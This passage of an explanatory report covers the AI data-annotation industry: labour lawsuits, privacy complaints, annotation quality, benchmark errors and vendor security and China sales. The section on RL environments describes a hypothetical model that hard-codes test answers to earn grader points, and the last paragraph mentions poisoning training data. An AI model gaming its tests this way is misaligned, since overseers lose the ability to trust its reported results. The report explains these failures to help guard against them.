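- the worker runs an independent business of the same kind

Scale disputed McKinney's claims. It had an argument on the first condition, because annotators can decide when to log on and whether to take a task, though the time limits and screenshots weaken that argument. The second condition was a much bigger problem, because a company that sells labelled data would find it hard to show that labelling data is outside its usual business, and failing one condition is enough to lose.

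The two sides settled before trial. Scale agreed to pay $12.5 million without admitting liability, and the court has given the settlement preliminary approval. It covers people who worked as contributors for Scale while living in California between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026, including those who came through HireArt. If lawyers took a third and 10,000 people shared the rest, each would receive about $830.

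That is a little over 1% of Scale's 2025 revenue. King & Siegel, an employment law firm that advertises for clients with similar claims, sees the settlement as a sign that the ABC test is hard for such companies to pass. This is probably right, but a settlement sets no precedent, so other vendors can still argue that their annotators are contractors.

Other vendors face the same claim. Clarkson, the law firm behind McKinney's suit, brought a similar one against Surge AI in 2025, alleging that Surge tightly controlled its contractors' work and did not pay them for the long training and tests required before starting a project. Dzieza wrote in *Another AI data annotation company gets sued* that both problems had been systemic in the industry two years earlier. In May 2026, another suit accused a hiring startup that supplies workers to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta of misclassifying more than 30,000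 people (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*).

A second wage suit against Scale followed McKinney's within weeks. In May 2025, a former full-time employee alleged that Scale had given her no meal or rest breaks and had discouraged her from recording overtime. Her claim is different because nobody disputed that she was an employee.

### Psychological harm

Labs that want their chatbots to refuse requests for help with violence need people to write examples of such requests. On 17 January 2025, six Outlier contractors filed a proposed class action, *Schuster v. Scale AI*, in federal court. They said that engaging with "deeply unsettling, often traumatic" material had caused them severe psychological harm, according to ClassAction.org's *Outlier AI Taskers File Class Action Lawsuit*. Their work included writing prompts about violence and abuse, and they say Scale did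 not protect them adequately.

Scale disputed these claims too. The suit is harder to judge than the wage cases, because the labs do need this material and the workers had agreed to train chatbots. Much depends on what Scale told the workers beforehand and whether they could turn down a disturbing task without losing other work. There seems to be no public report of a judgment or settlement.

Counselling is one safeguard, but contractors usually have to arrange their own. In a survey of US data workers by the Communications Workers of America union, only 23% had health insurance from an employer. A union's survey may attract people who are already unhappy with their jobs, but the low figure is unsurprising in an industry that relies on contractors.

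### Government inquiries

Around the spring of 2024, under President Biden, the US Department of Labor began investigating whether Scale complied with the Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal law on minimum wages and overtime. The inquiry became public on 6 March 2025, when Scale confirmed it (SiliconANGLE's *Scale AI faces probe* (2025)). Scale said it had spent the year explaining its business model to the department, and that feedback from contributors was "overwhelmingly positive" (Claims Journal's *Labor Department Investigating Nvidia, Amazon-Backed Startup Scale AI* (2025)).

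The department closed the investigation in May 2025, and Scale said it was "pleased with the update", according to *US Department of Labor closes investigation into Scale AI* (Babu, 2025). The department also dropped its inquiries into HireArt and Upwork. The closure removed the threat of a federal penalty, but it is weak evidence that Scale's pay was lawful, because a regulator can close a case for many reasons and a new administration had taken office since the investigation began.

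San Francisco's Office of Labor Standards Enforcement, which enforces local rules on minimum wage, overtime and sick leave, then opened its own investigation. Scale confirmed this to Business Insider (2025) in September 2025, and said it was cooperating and complied with all labour laws. The city does not seem to have announced a result.

### The monitoring complaint

On 27 October 2026 the Vienna-based privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale over the tracking of Outlier workers, under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It acted for two workers in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. Scale has no main office in the EU, so no single regulator takes the lead, and noyb filed each complaint in the worker's own country (Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*). DiPLab, the French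 association Intérêt à Agir and the security researchers Reversing.Works worked with noyb.

The main complaint is about trackers, small programs in a web page that send information about a visitor to other companies. The researchers found up to 19 of them on Outlier. According to noyb, trackers linked to TikTok, LinkedIn, Facebook and others received details such as the worker's internet address and the page they were on. Lisa Steinfeld Leiser, a lawyer at noyb, asked, "Why should LinkedIn or Facebook know which tasks you're working on?"

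The French complaint alleges that Fullstory, a service that records how people use websites, logged cursor movements and typing while the page sent data out every few seconds (EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026)). DiPLab found that someone could turn the resulting file into a video of the whole work session. The Dutch complaint relies on a recording of one worker's network traffic on 22 May 2026, which showed connections to Fullstory, LinkedIn, Google and several others.

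The workers also say that Persona's identity checks are invasive and that Outlier repeated them without explanation. Four of them asked Outlier for copies of their personal data between December 2025 and May 2026 and, according to the complaints, never got an answer.

Scale replied on 28 October that the allegations were "unfounded and inaccurate". It said that it discloses its practices, that contributors consent to them, and that the tools prevent fraud, protect customers' secrets and ensure that payments are accurate. It also said that contributors turn on the screen recorder themselves, and that Scale does not sell their personal data or use it to train customers' models.

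These replies leave much of the complaint unanswered. The screen recorder is separate from the web trackers, so turning it on does not show that a worker agreed to Fullstory recording their typing. Preventing fraud is a good reason to check a face or record a screen, but not to send data to TikTok. According to Outlier's privacy policy, Scale shares personal information with social media and advertising networks for marketing. The remaining dispute is largely about what data the trackers sent during paid work and whether Scale had a legal basis for sending it.

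The GDPR requires people to give consent freely, so consent is a weak legal basis when someone has to agree in order to get paid. Scale seems to recognise this problem in its notice about the screen recorder. Popular AI points out that Scale says there that it relies on its "legitimate interests" rather than on consent. That legal ground requires Scale to weigh its needs against the worker's rights.

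noyb and DiPLab are campaigning against this kind of surveillance, so they are not neutral. But regulators can check the technical claims easily, since anyone with an Outlier account can watch which companies their browser contacts. No regulator has ruled yet. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, which for Scale would be just under $40 million. Le Bonniec also pointed out that Italy's regulator fined the delivery company Glovo in 2021 over incentives similar to Outlier's bonuses.

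### Flexible work at good rates?

Vendors attract annotators with flexible hours and good pay. Their defenders can argue that a rate that looks low in San Francisco may be well above what people earn in Manila or Nairobi. Published pay rates vary widely and depend heavily on whether the calculation includes unpaid time.

| Work | Place or date | Hourly pay | Counts unpaid time? |
|---|---|---|---|
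| Appen's work for Google | US | $10 | No |
| Outlier, as promised to recruits, according to McKinney | California | $25–40 | No |
| Outlier job listings | May 2024 | $30–60 | No |
| Outlier, one worker's estimate | US | Under $5 | Yes |
| Outlier, one language worker's estimate | Portugal | About $4 | Yes |
| Mercor's Musen project | November 2025 | $21, then $16 on a new project | No |
| Mercor, lawyers with experience in China | One advertisement | $70–80 | No |

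Mercor's lawyers are well paid by almost any local standard. Pay compares worst with local standards for some Outlier workers in rich countries. The American's estimate of under $5 an hour is below the US federal minimum wage of $7.25, and a second Portuguese worker told AlgorithmWatch that their pay was roughly the minimum wage before counting unpaid hours and certainly below it after.

These are a few people's own estimates, and unhappy workers are more likely to talk to a campaigning group. Unpaid time alone cannot explain such low pay, because a worker on $30 an hour would have to spend five-sixths of their hours unpaid to average $5. The workers probably had lower posted rates to begin with, or lost pay when their tasks ran over the time limits.

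The argument may well be true in poorer countries, but it does little to answer Casilli's finding, because annotators can earn more than their neighbours and still earn little for people with their education. Annotators whose only alternative is no job are better off with the work, but the lack of alternatives also puts them in a poor position to ask for more.

How flexible the work is also depends on how much the annotator needs the money. A lawyer with a practice can treat the pay from six hours a week for Mercor as a bonus and skip the work in a busy month. Le Bonniec's description, "You work when the platform wants you to", applies to someone who lives on Outlier's tasks and has to be at the computer when they appear.

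Annotators have little power to change these terms, partly because their employers have little power over the labs. SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies multinational companies, found one data-work firm that earned 48% of its profits from a single technology company, while Amazon had 18 suppliers, according to Tech Policy Press' *Data Work Is Too Secretive*. When Appen's US workers asked for $14 an hour instead of $10, Google ended its contract with Appen.

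## How good is the data, and who checks it?

Checking an annotator's work thoroughly often means redoing the task, which costs about as much as doing it the first time, so vendors use cheaper checks. They give the same item to several annotators and measure how often they agree, mix in questions with known answers, and send some of the work to expert reviewers or to a language model that grades it.

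### Votes and agreement scores

If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. All three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2). With five such annotators, the vote is right 94.2% of the time. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) credits a 2008 study with making the method popular among language researchers, by showing that combined votes from non-experts could match the quality of experts' work.

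Voting works less well if annotators share mistakes. If the instructions for one photograph in ten mislead everybody, and each annotator is right eight times out of nine on the rest, each is still right 80% of the time overall. But a vote of three is right only about 87% of the time, and even a thousand annotators could not get past 90%. ImageNet's misleadingly named "keyboard" category had this problem, because extra votes from people who had misread the word would only have confirmed the mistake.

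Majority voting makes labels less accurate when each labeller is more likely to be wrong than right. If three people independently answer a yes-or-no medical question, each with a 40% chance of being correct, the majority will be correct only 35% of the time. A lab that needs medical answers therefore gains more from one good doctor than from a larger crowd.

Vendors often don't know the right answer, so they also measure how often two annotators give the same one. Some agreement happens by luck, and an agreement score removes it:

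score = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other 60% of the time in 2019. Luck alone would produce 25% agreement, so their score is 0.35/0.75, or 0.47. A researcher and a Scale annotator agreed 38% to 46% of the time, for a score between 0.17 and 0.28. A low score can mean careless work, unclear instructions or a question with no single right answer.

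### Hidden tests and expert review

Hidden questions with known answers catch people who guess, but they work slowly. Suppose one task in ten is a hidden yes-or-no test, and annotators must get at least eight out of ten tests right to stay. Someone guessing at random has only about a 5% chance of passing, but it takes 100 tasks to reach a verdict, and by then the vendor may have delivered some of the guesser's work. An annotator who is right 80% of the time would fail almost a third of the time. A vendor that wants to keep its good annotators has to lower the pass mark or wait for more results, and either choice keeps bad annotators on the job for longer.

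Hidden tests also work only for questions with one right answer. A legal memo doesn't have one, so a vendor that sells memos has to pay a second lawyer to read them. Reading an existing memo is quicker than writing a new one, but it means the second lawyer's opinion is no longer independent of the first lawyer's.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured a similar effect in an experiment with 410 annotators who labelled texts on subjective questions. Annotators who saw labels suggested by a language model worked no faster than the others, but they felt more confident and adopted the suggestions often enough to change the overall mix of labels significantly. When the researchers used these labels to grade language models, the models' scores went up.

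Vendors face the same risk whenever annotators start from a model's draft, as they do in much of Scale's work. The risk is smaller with lidar, because the annotator can check the software's box against a photograph, while a chemist reviewing a plausible paragraph may have only memory to check it against.

### Spam on a Google project

Inc., a business magazine, obtained internal Scale documents about "Bulba Experts", a programme to train Google's AI systems that was supposed to employ experts in the relevant fields. According to Futurism's summary of Inc.'s report, between March 2023 and April 2024 contractors flooded the programme with what the documents called spam. The documents described gibberish, incorrect information and reasoning written by a chatbot. In many cases Scale still paid the people who sent it. The contractors worked through Remotasks and Outlier, and a former contributor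 quoted in *AI Management* (2025) said that the project did not check who they were at first.

Joe Osborne, Scale's spokesman, told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that Scale had safeguards "to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". Both accounts could be largely true. Scale received a lot of bad work and noticed some of it, since its own documents describe the problem. Nobody has published a figure for how much of the bad work reached Google. Google planned to spend more with Scale in 2025 than in 2024, so it must have found enough of the data useful.

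Scale also rated its contractors individually. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes spreadsheets that labelled people "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating". Such labels are difficult to act on, because paying cheats wastes money and wrongly withholding pay from honest workers invites wage claims like those Scale has faced.

Meta, too, reportedly found Scale's data below standard and turned to Mercor and Surge, even after buying 49% of the company. The source is casilli.fr's *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership* (2025), a critical blog post that relays a TechCrunch report. This account is second-hand and gives no measure of quality, but it is more telling than an ordinary customer's complaint because Meta had a financial reason to prefer Scale.

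### Annotators who use chatbots

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33% to 46% of crowd workers had used a language model for a simple writing job. They paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk a dollar each to summarise medical abstracts in about 100 words. They trained a detector on summaries people wrote before ChatGPT existed and on summaries they generated with ChatGPT. The detector flagged 15 of the 46 summaries they collected with a strict threshold and 21 with a looser one.

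The researchers also recorded keystrokes. Workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the detector classed all five as human, so it probably did not misclassify much honest work. But 46 summaries is a very small sample, and allowing for chance, the true share could have been from about 20% to 61%.

The team repeated the experiment with 168 people on Prolific, a marketplace designed for research, and again found that about a third had used a chatbot. It then gave 720 people different versions of the task. Asking people directly not to use a chatbot, and showing the text as an image so that they could not copy it, cut the estimated share using one from 27.6% to 15.9% (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*). Only 11 of the 31 people whom the researchers caught through strong evidence, such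 as impossibly fast work, admitted using a chatbot.

The chatbot summaries kept 40% of the keywords that carried essential information, against 31% for summaries that people wrote, but they were also much more alike. This might not bother a customer who only wanted good summaries, but it should bother an AI lab. The lab pays for human work to get something its own model cannot supply, and it could have produced the same text itself for a fraction of a cent.

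In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin gave the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy to about 50 people on each of two marketplaces, Prolific and Mechanical Turk. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports signs of chatbot use in 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. On Prolific, a polite request not to use AI removed the signs. On Mechanical Turk, blocking copy and paste reduced chatbot use but made the answers worse, probably because some of those workers were not going to make much effort either way. Xu and Malkin could not be certain who had used a chatbot and relied mainly on signs such as pasted text.

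The fall on Prolific from a third to 8% may not be a trend, since giving an opinion on drones is easier than summarising a medical paper. Velutharambath and colleagues asked 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers whether they had seen chatbot text in them, and 44 had. Among researchers with more than five years' experience the figure was 60%, which suggests that some of the less experienced researchers had missed it. Six of the 44 had included such answers in their data without any special treatment.

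Ordinary attention checks, such as "select 'disagree' for the third option", are little help because chatbots pass them easily. Chatbots also make majority votes less accurate. If 40% of annotators consult the same chatbot, at least two out of any three will have done so on 35% of items, and the chatbot's answer wins the vote on those items. If the chatbot is right 80% of the time, the vote on those items is also right 80% of the time, compared with 89.6% for three people who answer independently and are each right 80% of the time. The agreement score still goes up, because copied answers match.

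All these studies looked at open marketplaces where people do a few minutes of work for strangers. Vendors check identities, interview candidates and sometimes record screens, so their rates of cheating may be lower. But a specialist who cheats on a six-hour task gains much more, especially where the vendor pays for each accepted task. No vendor seems to have published its own rate.

### Environments that reward the wrong behaviour

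A wrong label on a photograph spoils one training example, but a mistake in the grader of an RL environment can spoil thousands of attempts, because training makes the model repeat whatever earned points.

In a hypothetical coding task, a model has to fix a shop's program that charges the wrong postage. The grader runs three tests, which the model can read. One checks that a 2 kg parcel to France costs €15. Out of 64 attempts, perhaps three fix the calculation, and two others leave it broken but add lines that return the expected answer for each test. The grader gives all five full marks, so training makes both approaches more likely.

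The proper repair is specific to this program, but hard-coding the expected answers works on every task whose tests the model can read. Over hundreds of such tasks, this earns the model points and becomes a habit. The model's score rises even if it has learned nothing about fixing bugs. A vendor that looked only at the pass rate would not notice, because five successes in 64 attempts is the kind of difficulty labs ask for. Someone has to read a sample of the successful attempts, or the vendor has to keep some tests hidden, with parcels the model has never seen.

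Human graders can cause the same problem. In 2019, the choices of OpenAI's annotators taught a summarising model to copy. A faulty task also wastes the lab's computing, which often costs more than the task.

### Humanity's Last Exam

In January 2025 Scale and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, released a test called Humanity's Last Exam. Its final version has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects, with short or multiple-choice answers that a language model can mark. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, and the organisers offered $500,000 in prizes.

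The organisers wanted questions too hard for the models of the time, so contributors first had to try each question on several leading models. The website rejected a question if a model gave the official answer, with some allowance for lucky guesses on multiple choice. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version published in Nature, contributors made more than 70,000 attempts and about 13,000 questions passed.

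This filter lets through both hard questions and questions whose official answer is wrong, because a model that answers one of the latter correctly is marked wrong. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had contained a wrong official answer, nearly all 3,500 of them would have passed, making up about 27% of the 13,000.

Graduate-level reviewers then cut the questions down to the final set. They were unlikely to remove all the errors, because the organisers did not expect them to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes, according to the preprint *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025).

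FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific papers, audited Humanity's Last Exam in July 2025. Its agent searched the literature for evidence on the 321 chemistry and biology questions that did not need an image, and FutureHouse asked independent experts to assess the results. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* gives a more exact figure, equal to about 93 questions. FutureHouse had an interest in showing that its agent could find errors people had missed, but it released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks, so others could inspect its judgements.

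The organisers replied that they had done their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, using several experts for each question and letting the original author respond, and had found disagreement on about 18%. The figure rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result, if they counted every question on which even one expert dissented. They argued that some answers come from unpublished laboratory experience, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. Both points are reasonable, but nobody outside the laboratory can check answers that rely on unpublished experience.

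Students from leading American universities worked through a sample of 200 questions, from which the organisers estimated a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole test. With a sample that size, the true rate could be between about 10% and 20%. ImageNet's team found an error rate of about 0.3% in its own test images. Checking has become far harder as the questions have moved from recognising dogs in pictures to doctoral-level research.

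Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, re-examined all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam for the Chinese company Alibaba, using both experts and language models. They accepted 668 as released, corrected 1,143 and left 689 undecided. Some corrections changed only the explanation accompanying an answer, which does not affect scores. On the corrected test, models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for example, rose from about 33% to 43%.

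Alibaba's own models were among those tested, and using models to check the answers may have biased some corrections towards the answers that models tend to give. Even so, no model in the main comparison overtook another after the corrections. The errors seem to have affected how capable models looked much more than which one looked best.

### Selling training data and tests

Scale also publishes leaderboards that rank AI models, and Mercor publishes tests such as APEX-SWE. Both sell training data to the companies whose models they grade. The Nature paper lists Scale and the Center for AI Safety as supporters of the research and declares no competing interests. Alexandr Wang, one of its senior supervisors, ran Scale when the journal received the paper. By the time it was published, he had moved to Meta, which competes with the labs whose models appear in its results.

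Low scores help a vendor sell data, and AfterQuery's launch pitch relied on them. Wrong official answers lower scores, so a vendor has less commercial reason than its customers to look for the errors. There is no evidence that Scale left errors in on purpose, and the filter explains most of them. The organisers also ran audits before release and later launched a public programme for reporting errors, which a company that only wanted low scores is unlikely to have done.

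A vendor also benefits when a lab's scores rise after it buys the vendor's data. If the same lawyers write the test and the training tasks, a model trained on those tasks will probably do better on the test even if no question appears in both, because it learns what those lawyers reward. Tests written by other organizations help to distinguish this effect from real improvement. In Mercor's experiment with GLM 4.7, for example, the model also improved on OpenAI's GDPval, so at least part of what it learned was not specific to Mercor's way of writing tasks.

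The conflict of interest is less serious for the labs, because they can test privately whether a vendor's data improves their models. Investors, journalists and government buyers usually see only the published scores. There are few obvious alternatives to using vendors as evaluators, because writing hard questions requires the experts vendors already recruit, and a lab that graded its own models would have a worse conflict.

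Outsiders such as FutureHouse and Alibaba could find the errors because the questions are public. But developers can also train models on public questions, so the Nature paper lists models released after the test separately. The organisers keep a private set of questions to detect this kind of cheating. Outsiders can't audit the answers in that set, so its accuracy depends on the same organisers whose public questions still drew disagreement about 15% of the time.

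## Do shared vendors leak secrets or help rivals?

Mercor works for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at the same time, and inevitably learns something about each lab's plans. In *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Hovde (2025) points out that successful vendors work closely with a lab while it trains a model, and help build the systems that supply the data. They can therefore learn a lot about the models the lab is developing and the skills it wants to improve. Hovde estimates that each leading lab spends about $1 billion a year on data services.

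### What an order reveals

Suppose a lab orders 400 tasks on shipping contracts. The vendor can guess from the subject that the lab wants to sell to shipping companies or their lawyers. The lab also has to explain how hard the tasks should be and how to grade the answers, for example whether a model should earn points for pointing out an ambiguous clause. If the lab asks for tasks that its current model solves in two attempts out of 64, the vendor knows that the model still fails at this work, perhaps months before the public can try it.

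A vendor can learn more from a series of orders than from a single one. If a lab buys legal tasks in spring and switches to biology in summer, its model has probably become good enough at law, or the lab has given up on law.

A rival could not copy a model from this information, because it includes neither the weights nor the training code. The rival would mostly save time by skipping approaches that had failed elsewhere and preparing for a competitor's next release. The information also goes out of date within months, as the tasks do.

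Labs buy from 20 to 30 vendors, which limits how much any one vendor knows but creates more places where secrets could leak. If each vendor had a 2% chance of a serious leak in a given year, and the leaks were independent, a lab with 25 vendors would have about a 40% chance of at least one. A single break-in at a vendor with many customers can expose all of them.

Employees can also take secrets with them when they leave, as Scale alleged when it sued Mercor. A change of ownership can expose secrets too, as several labs feared after Meta bought its stake in Scale. Buteau concluded from that episode that "neutrality is now part of the product".

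### The Scale files

In June 2025, the month of the Meta deal, TechRepublic reported that Scale had leaked confidential files about its work for Meta, Google and xAI. The files included Scale's ratings of individual contractors, who had no say in how Scale stored those ratings.

The leak became public while Scale was trying to persuade labs that Meta would not see their data. Google had already decided to leave, so the leak can't have been the reason, but it probably made it harder for Scale to keep the other labs.

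### The Mercor breach

On 30 March 2026 a hacking group called Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen 4 terabytes of data from Mercor. According to Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, the data allegedly included candidates' profiles and personal details, video interviews with experts, and source code. The reported price was $1 million for non-exclusive use, so the group could have sold the same files several times.

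Mercor was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, so a buyer could have bought the files for less than one day's pay. Kannegieter argues that if the files covered a substantial share of Mercor's projects, the contractors' pay alone would have been many times the price. The files were probably worth much less to a buyer than they had cost to make, since some of the tasks would already have been too easy for new models.

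The 4-terabyte figure came from the attackers, and it gives little idea of how much training data they had. An hour of compressed video takes up roughly a gigabyte, so 4,000 hours of recorded interviews would fill 4 terabytes without any tasks or rubrics. Text takes up much less space.

About a week after the claim, Kannegieter thought it was unclear how much annotated data or how many of the labs' methods had got out. A later account by ajing (2026), a blogger who worked from news articles and published security research, describes 84 workspaces in Airtable, an online database service. The workspaces reportedly held training data, grading rubrics and preference data made for OpenAI, Anthropic, Apple, Amazon, Meta and Google DeepMind. If so, one theft exposed how six competing companies decide what a good answer looks like. None of the six seems to have confirmed this.

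Meta paused its contracts with Mercor within days, reportedly because it feared that the theft had exposed how it develops its models. Lawyers began preparing class actions for people whose Social Security numbers and other personal information the attackers had taken. Contractors may have to watch for identity fraud for years, whereas a lab can replace leaked tasks. In November 硅星人Pro still listed the suits and Meta's pause among the industry's troubles, and there seems to be no public report of a judgment or settlement.

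The breach did surprisingly little damage to Mercor's business. In July, Dina wrote that Mercor had lost its contracts with Meta because of the breach, but Mercor's run rate had passed $2 billion in June and investors were discussing a valuation twice as high as before the breach. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still customers. These labs may have demanded better security in private. They also had little to gain by leaving, because switching vendors would not recover the stolen files, and the next vendor might be no more secure.

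Labs lose less in a break-in if annotators work on the lab's own platform, but this does not protect the workers' identity documents, which the vendor still needs. Kannegieter also wants the government to help, because the stolen data could reach Chinese labs that are trying to catch up. The National Security Agency already offers security services to defence contractors, and Kannegieter would extend similar services to the most important data vendors.

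### Selling the same know-how again

Vendors can help a lab's rivals without leaking any files. When a lab and its vendor spend months working out how to grade accounting tasks, the vendor's staff learn how to write good accounting rubrics. An exclusive contract can stop the vendor from reselling those tasks, but it's much harder to stop its staff from using what they have learned.

Roko's Basilisk's *The $500M Side Door* describes it as normal for vendors to develop methods on custom projects for labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, then use them to make a standard package for several buyers. Buyers get the grading rules as well as the tasks, and can skip months of trial and error that another lab paid for.

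The American labs benefit from this too. Anthropic's suppliers presumably know more because they have worked for OpenAI, and vice versa. To prevent all such borrowing, a lab would have to hire its own experts or pay for exclusive work, which for an RL environment costs four to five times the shared price. Most labs evidently accept some sharing among themselves, and the political argument is about buyers in China.

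### Chinese labs as customers

In August 2026 Forbes reported that the largest American data vendors were selling to Chinese labs. Their sales teams had gone to a machine-learning conference in Seoul expecting to meet American customers, but also met Chinese labs that had brought lists of the data they wanted. Tencent had prepared a request for data on finance, cybersecurity and AI systems that improve themselves.

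US law did not prevent these sales. Mercor had hired a manager for its customers in the region, and Edwin Chen, Surge's chief executive, had travelled to China to meet lab executives. Surge and AfterQuery said they did not disclose their customers, and Mercor declined to comment. None of the three denied the sales.

Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese labs together spend roughly $500 million a year on all kinds of data labelling, a figure it got second-hand from Tencent and ByteDance executives. EconoTimes notes that Forbes gave no separate amount for RL environments.

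AfterQuery had at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers. Judging by its monthly sales, Mercor took in about $350 million in the second quarter, so the 2% that came from Chinese labs was about $7 million, or $28 million a year. Together the two companies account for about $80 million of the $500 million.

The other $420 million would have had to come from Surge, Turing and smaller vendors. Surge and Turing's latest known revenues total about $1.7 billion, so if those two supplied the full $420 million, Chinese labs would have provided about a quarter of their sales. That is possible, but it is a far larger share than Mercor's.

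Chinese reporting also suggests that $500 million may be too high. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) puts China's whole budget for core high-end data at between one and two billion yuan, or roughly $150 million to $300 million. That category is narrower than the one the $500 million covers, so both figures may be right. A few hundred million dollars a year seems a safer estimate.

China matters much more to AfterQuery than to Mercor. At AfterQuery's April run rate of just over $100 million, $50 million would have been almost half its revenue. Its sales had probably grown a lot by August, when Forbes published the $50 million figure, so the true share was probably lower.

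### What the Chinese labs bought

Forbes described communications suggesting a purchase arrangement between Mercor and an Alibaba employee, but did not say what Mercor had sold. In November the newsletter ChinaTalk reported that data it had reviewed indicated Mercor had sold Alibaba RL environments for software engineering. ChinaTalk linked nine vendors to Chinese labs: Mercor, Surge, Turing, AfterQuery, Abundant, Pareto, Deccan AI, Eaglepoint and Invisible. The strength of its evidence and the kind of work varied by company, so the list does not establish that all nine sold environments.

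Mercor has also published a guide describing how it trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on 1,928 tasks written by specialists. On a separate set of 480 tasks, the share the model solved on the first attempt rose from 16% to 27%. Anyone can download and train many Qwen models, so this is weak evidence of a sale to Alibaba, but it is better evidence that Mercor's tasks would be worth buying for a Chinese lab.

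The research firm SemiAnalysis believes that Surge sold environments to the Chinese labs Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these environments played a huge part in improving Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. SemiAnalysis is inferring this from outside the labs, and neither lab seems to have published a comparison of its model trained with and without the environments, which would test the claim.

Some environments could be dangerous as well as commercially useful, such as those that train a model to break into computers or plan work with viruses. ChinaTalk raised this risk but did not establish that any reported sale covered cybersecurity or biology. It also cautioned that practice at ordinary coding does not necessarily make a model good at hacking. Tencent's request shows that at least one Chinese lab wanted cybersecurity data, though such data can also train a model to defend its owner's systems.

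### Vendors that also work for the Pentagon

Several of the same vendors sell to the US government. Surge has listed the US Army and Air Force as customers, and Mercor told its staff in July 2026 that it had won a federal contract. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman and former chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that a company doing business with the US government should not also help "a Pentagon-designated Chinese military company" build better AI (King 2026, *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*).

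People's Daily Online's *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety in AI* (2026), a reply from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, pointed out that one of the companies McCaul had in mind got only about 2% of its revenue from China. Mercor would therefore lose very little by meeting McCaul's demand and giving up those customers. But the data behind that small share of revenue could still be important to the lab that receives it.

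In 2024 Scale walked away from a deal with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, on national security grounds, while its rivals kept selling. The decision suited Scale commercially, because the company was marketing itself to the Pentagon as a trusted supplier.

Vendors have since used the issue against each other. In early December 2026, founders of micro1 and Scale publicly criticised Mercor for selling to Chinese customers, according to the Russian business site RB.RU, which cited Forbes. Mercor's chief executive, Foody, confirmed the sales, said they brought in less than 1% of revenue, and rejected the accusation that Mercor was helping Chinese labs copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Micro1 and Scale compete with Mercor for American labs' business, so they stand to gain if those labs lose confidence in it.

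Foody's 1% and the earlier 2% can both be right. By October, Sacra put Mercor's annual revenue run rate at $3 billion, and 1% of that is $30 million, almost the same as 2% of annualized second-quarter revenue. Mercor's Chinese business may have stayed the same size while the rest of the company grew.

### Extending the bulk-data rule

The best-developed proposal to stop the sales builds on an existing rule about personal data. In February 2024 President Biden signed an order that declared bulk sales of Americans' personal data to China and some other countries a threat to national security. The order relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreign countries in an emergency. By April 2025 the Justice Department had written the detailed rule. A data broker that sells Americans' location or genetic data in bulk to a Chinese company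 now risks civil and criminal penalties.

The rule excludes data that does not relate to an individual, including trade secrets. A rubric for a tax return describes a task, not a person, so the rule does not stop a vendor from selling it to Tencent. Dagher proposes that the president sign a new order covering "AI development services", and that the Justice Department then write a matching rule.

Dagher's rule would ban sales to a list of Chinese AI developers. For any other customer, the vendor would have to find out who owns the company and what it will train with the data. For example, if a new firm in Singapore ordered 2,000 finance tasks, the vendor would have to check whether a listed Chinese lab was behind the order, and would be liable if it ignored obvious signs. The government would update the lists of developers and kinds of data as the market changed.

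The First Amendment protects the publication of information, and the emergency powers law exempts "informational materials" from direct regulation. To avoid both obstacles, Dagher's proposal would regulate only data made as a service to a customer's specification and leave alone any dataset open to the public.

The rule could leave a large gap, because vendors sell some of the data Chinese labs want in standard packages to several buyers. These packages look more like published material than custom orders do, so a vendor could argue that the rule did not cover them. The government would have to show that a private package sold to five customers is still a service.

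### The wider case from Americans for Responsible Innovation

Hovde's paper, published a year before Dagher's, focuses more on foreign investors and suppliers entering the United States. Hovde warns that a Chinese investor in an American vendor could gain access to valuable datasets and to what the vendor knows about its customers' research. American labs could also come to depend on a vendor under a rival country's control, which could cut off supplies or poison the data by adding wrong examples to make a model misbehave. Hovde also warns that foreign vendors could come to dominate the world market, leaving the United States unable to see how others train their models.

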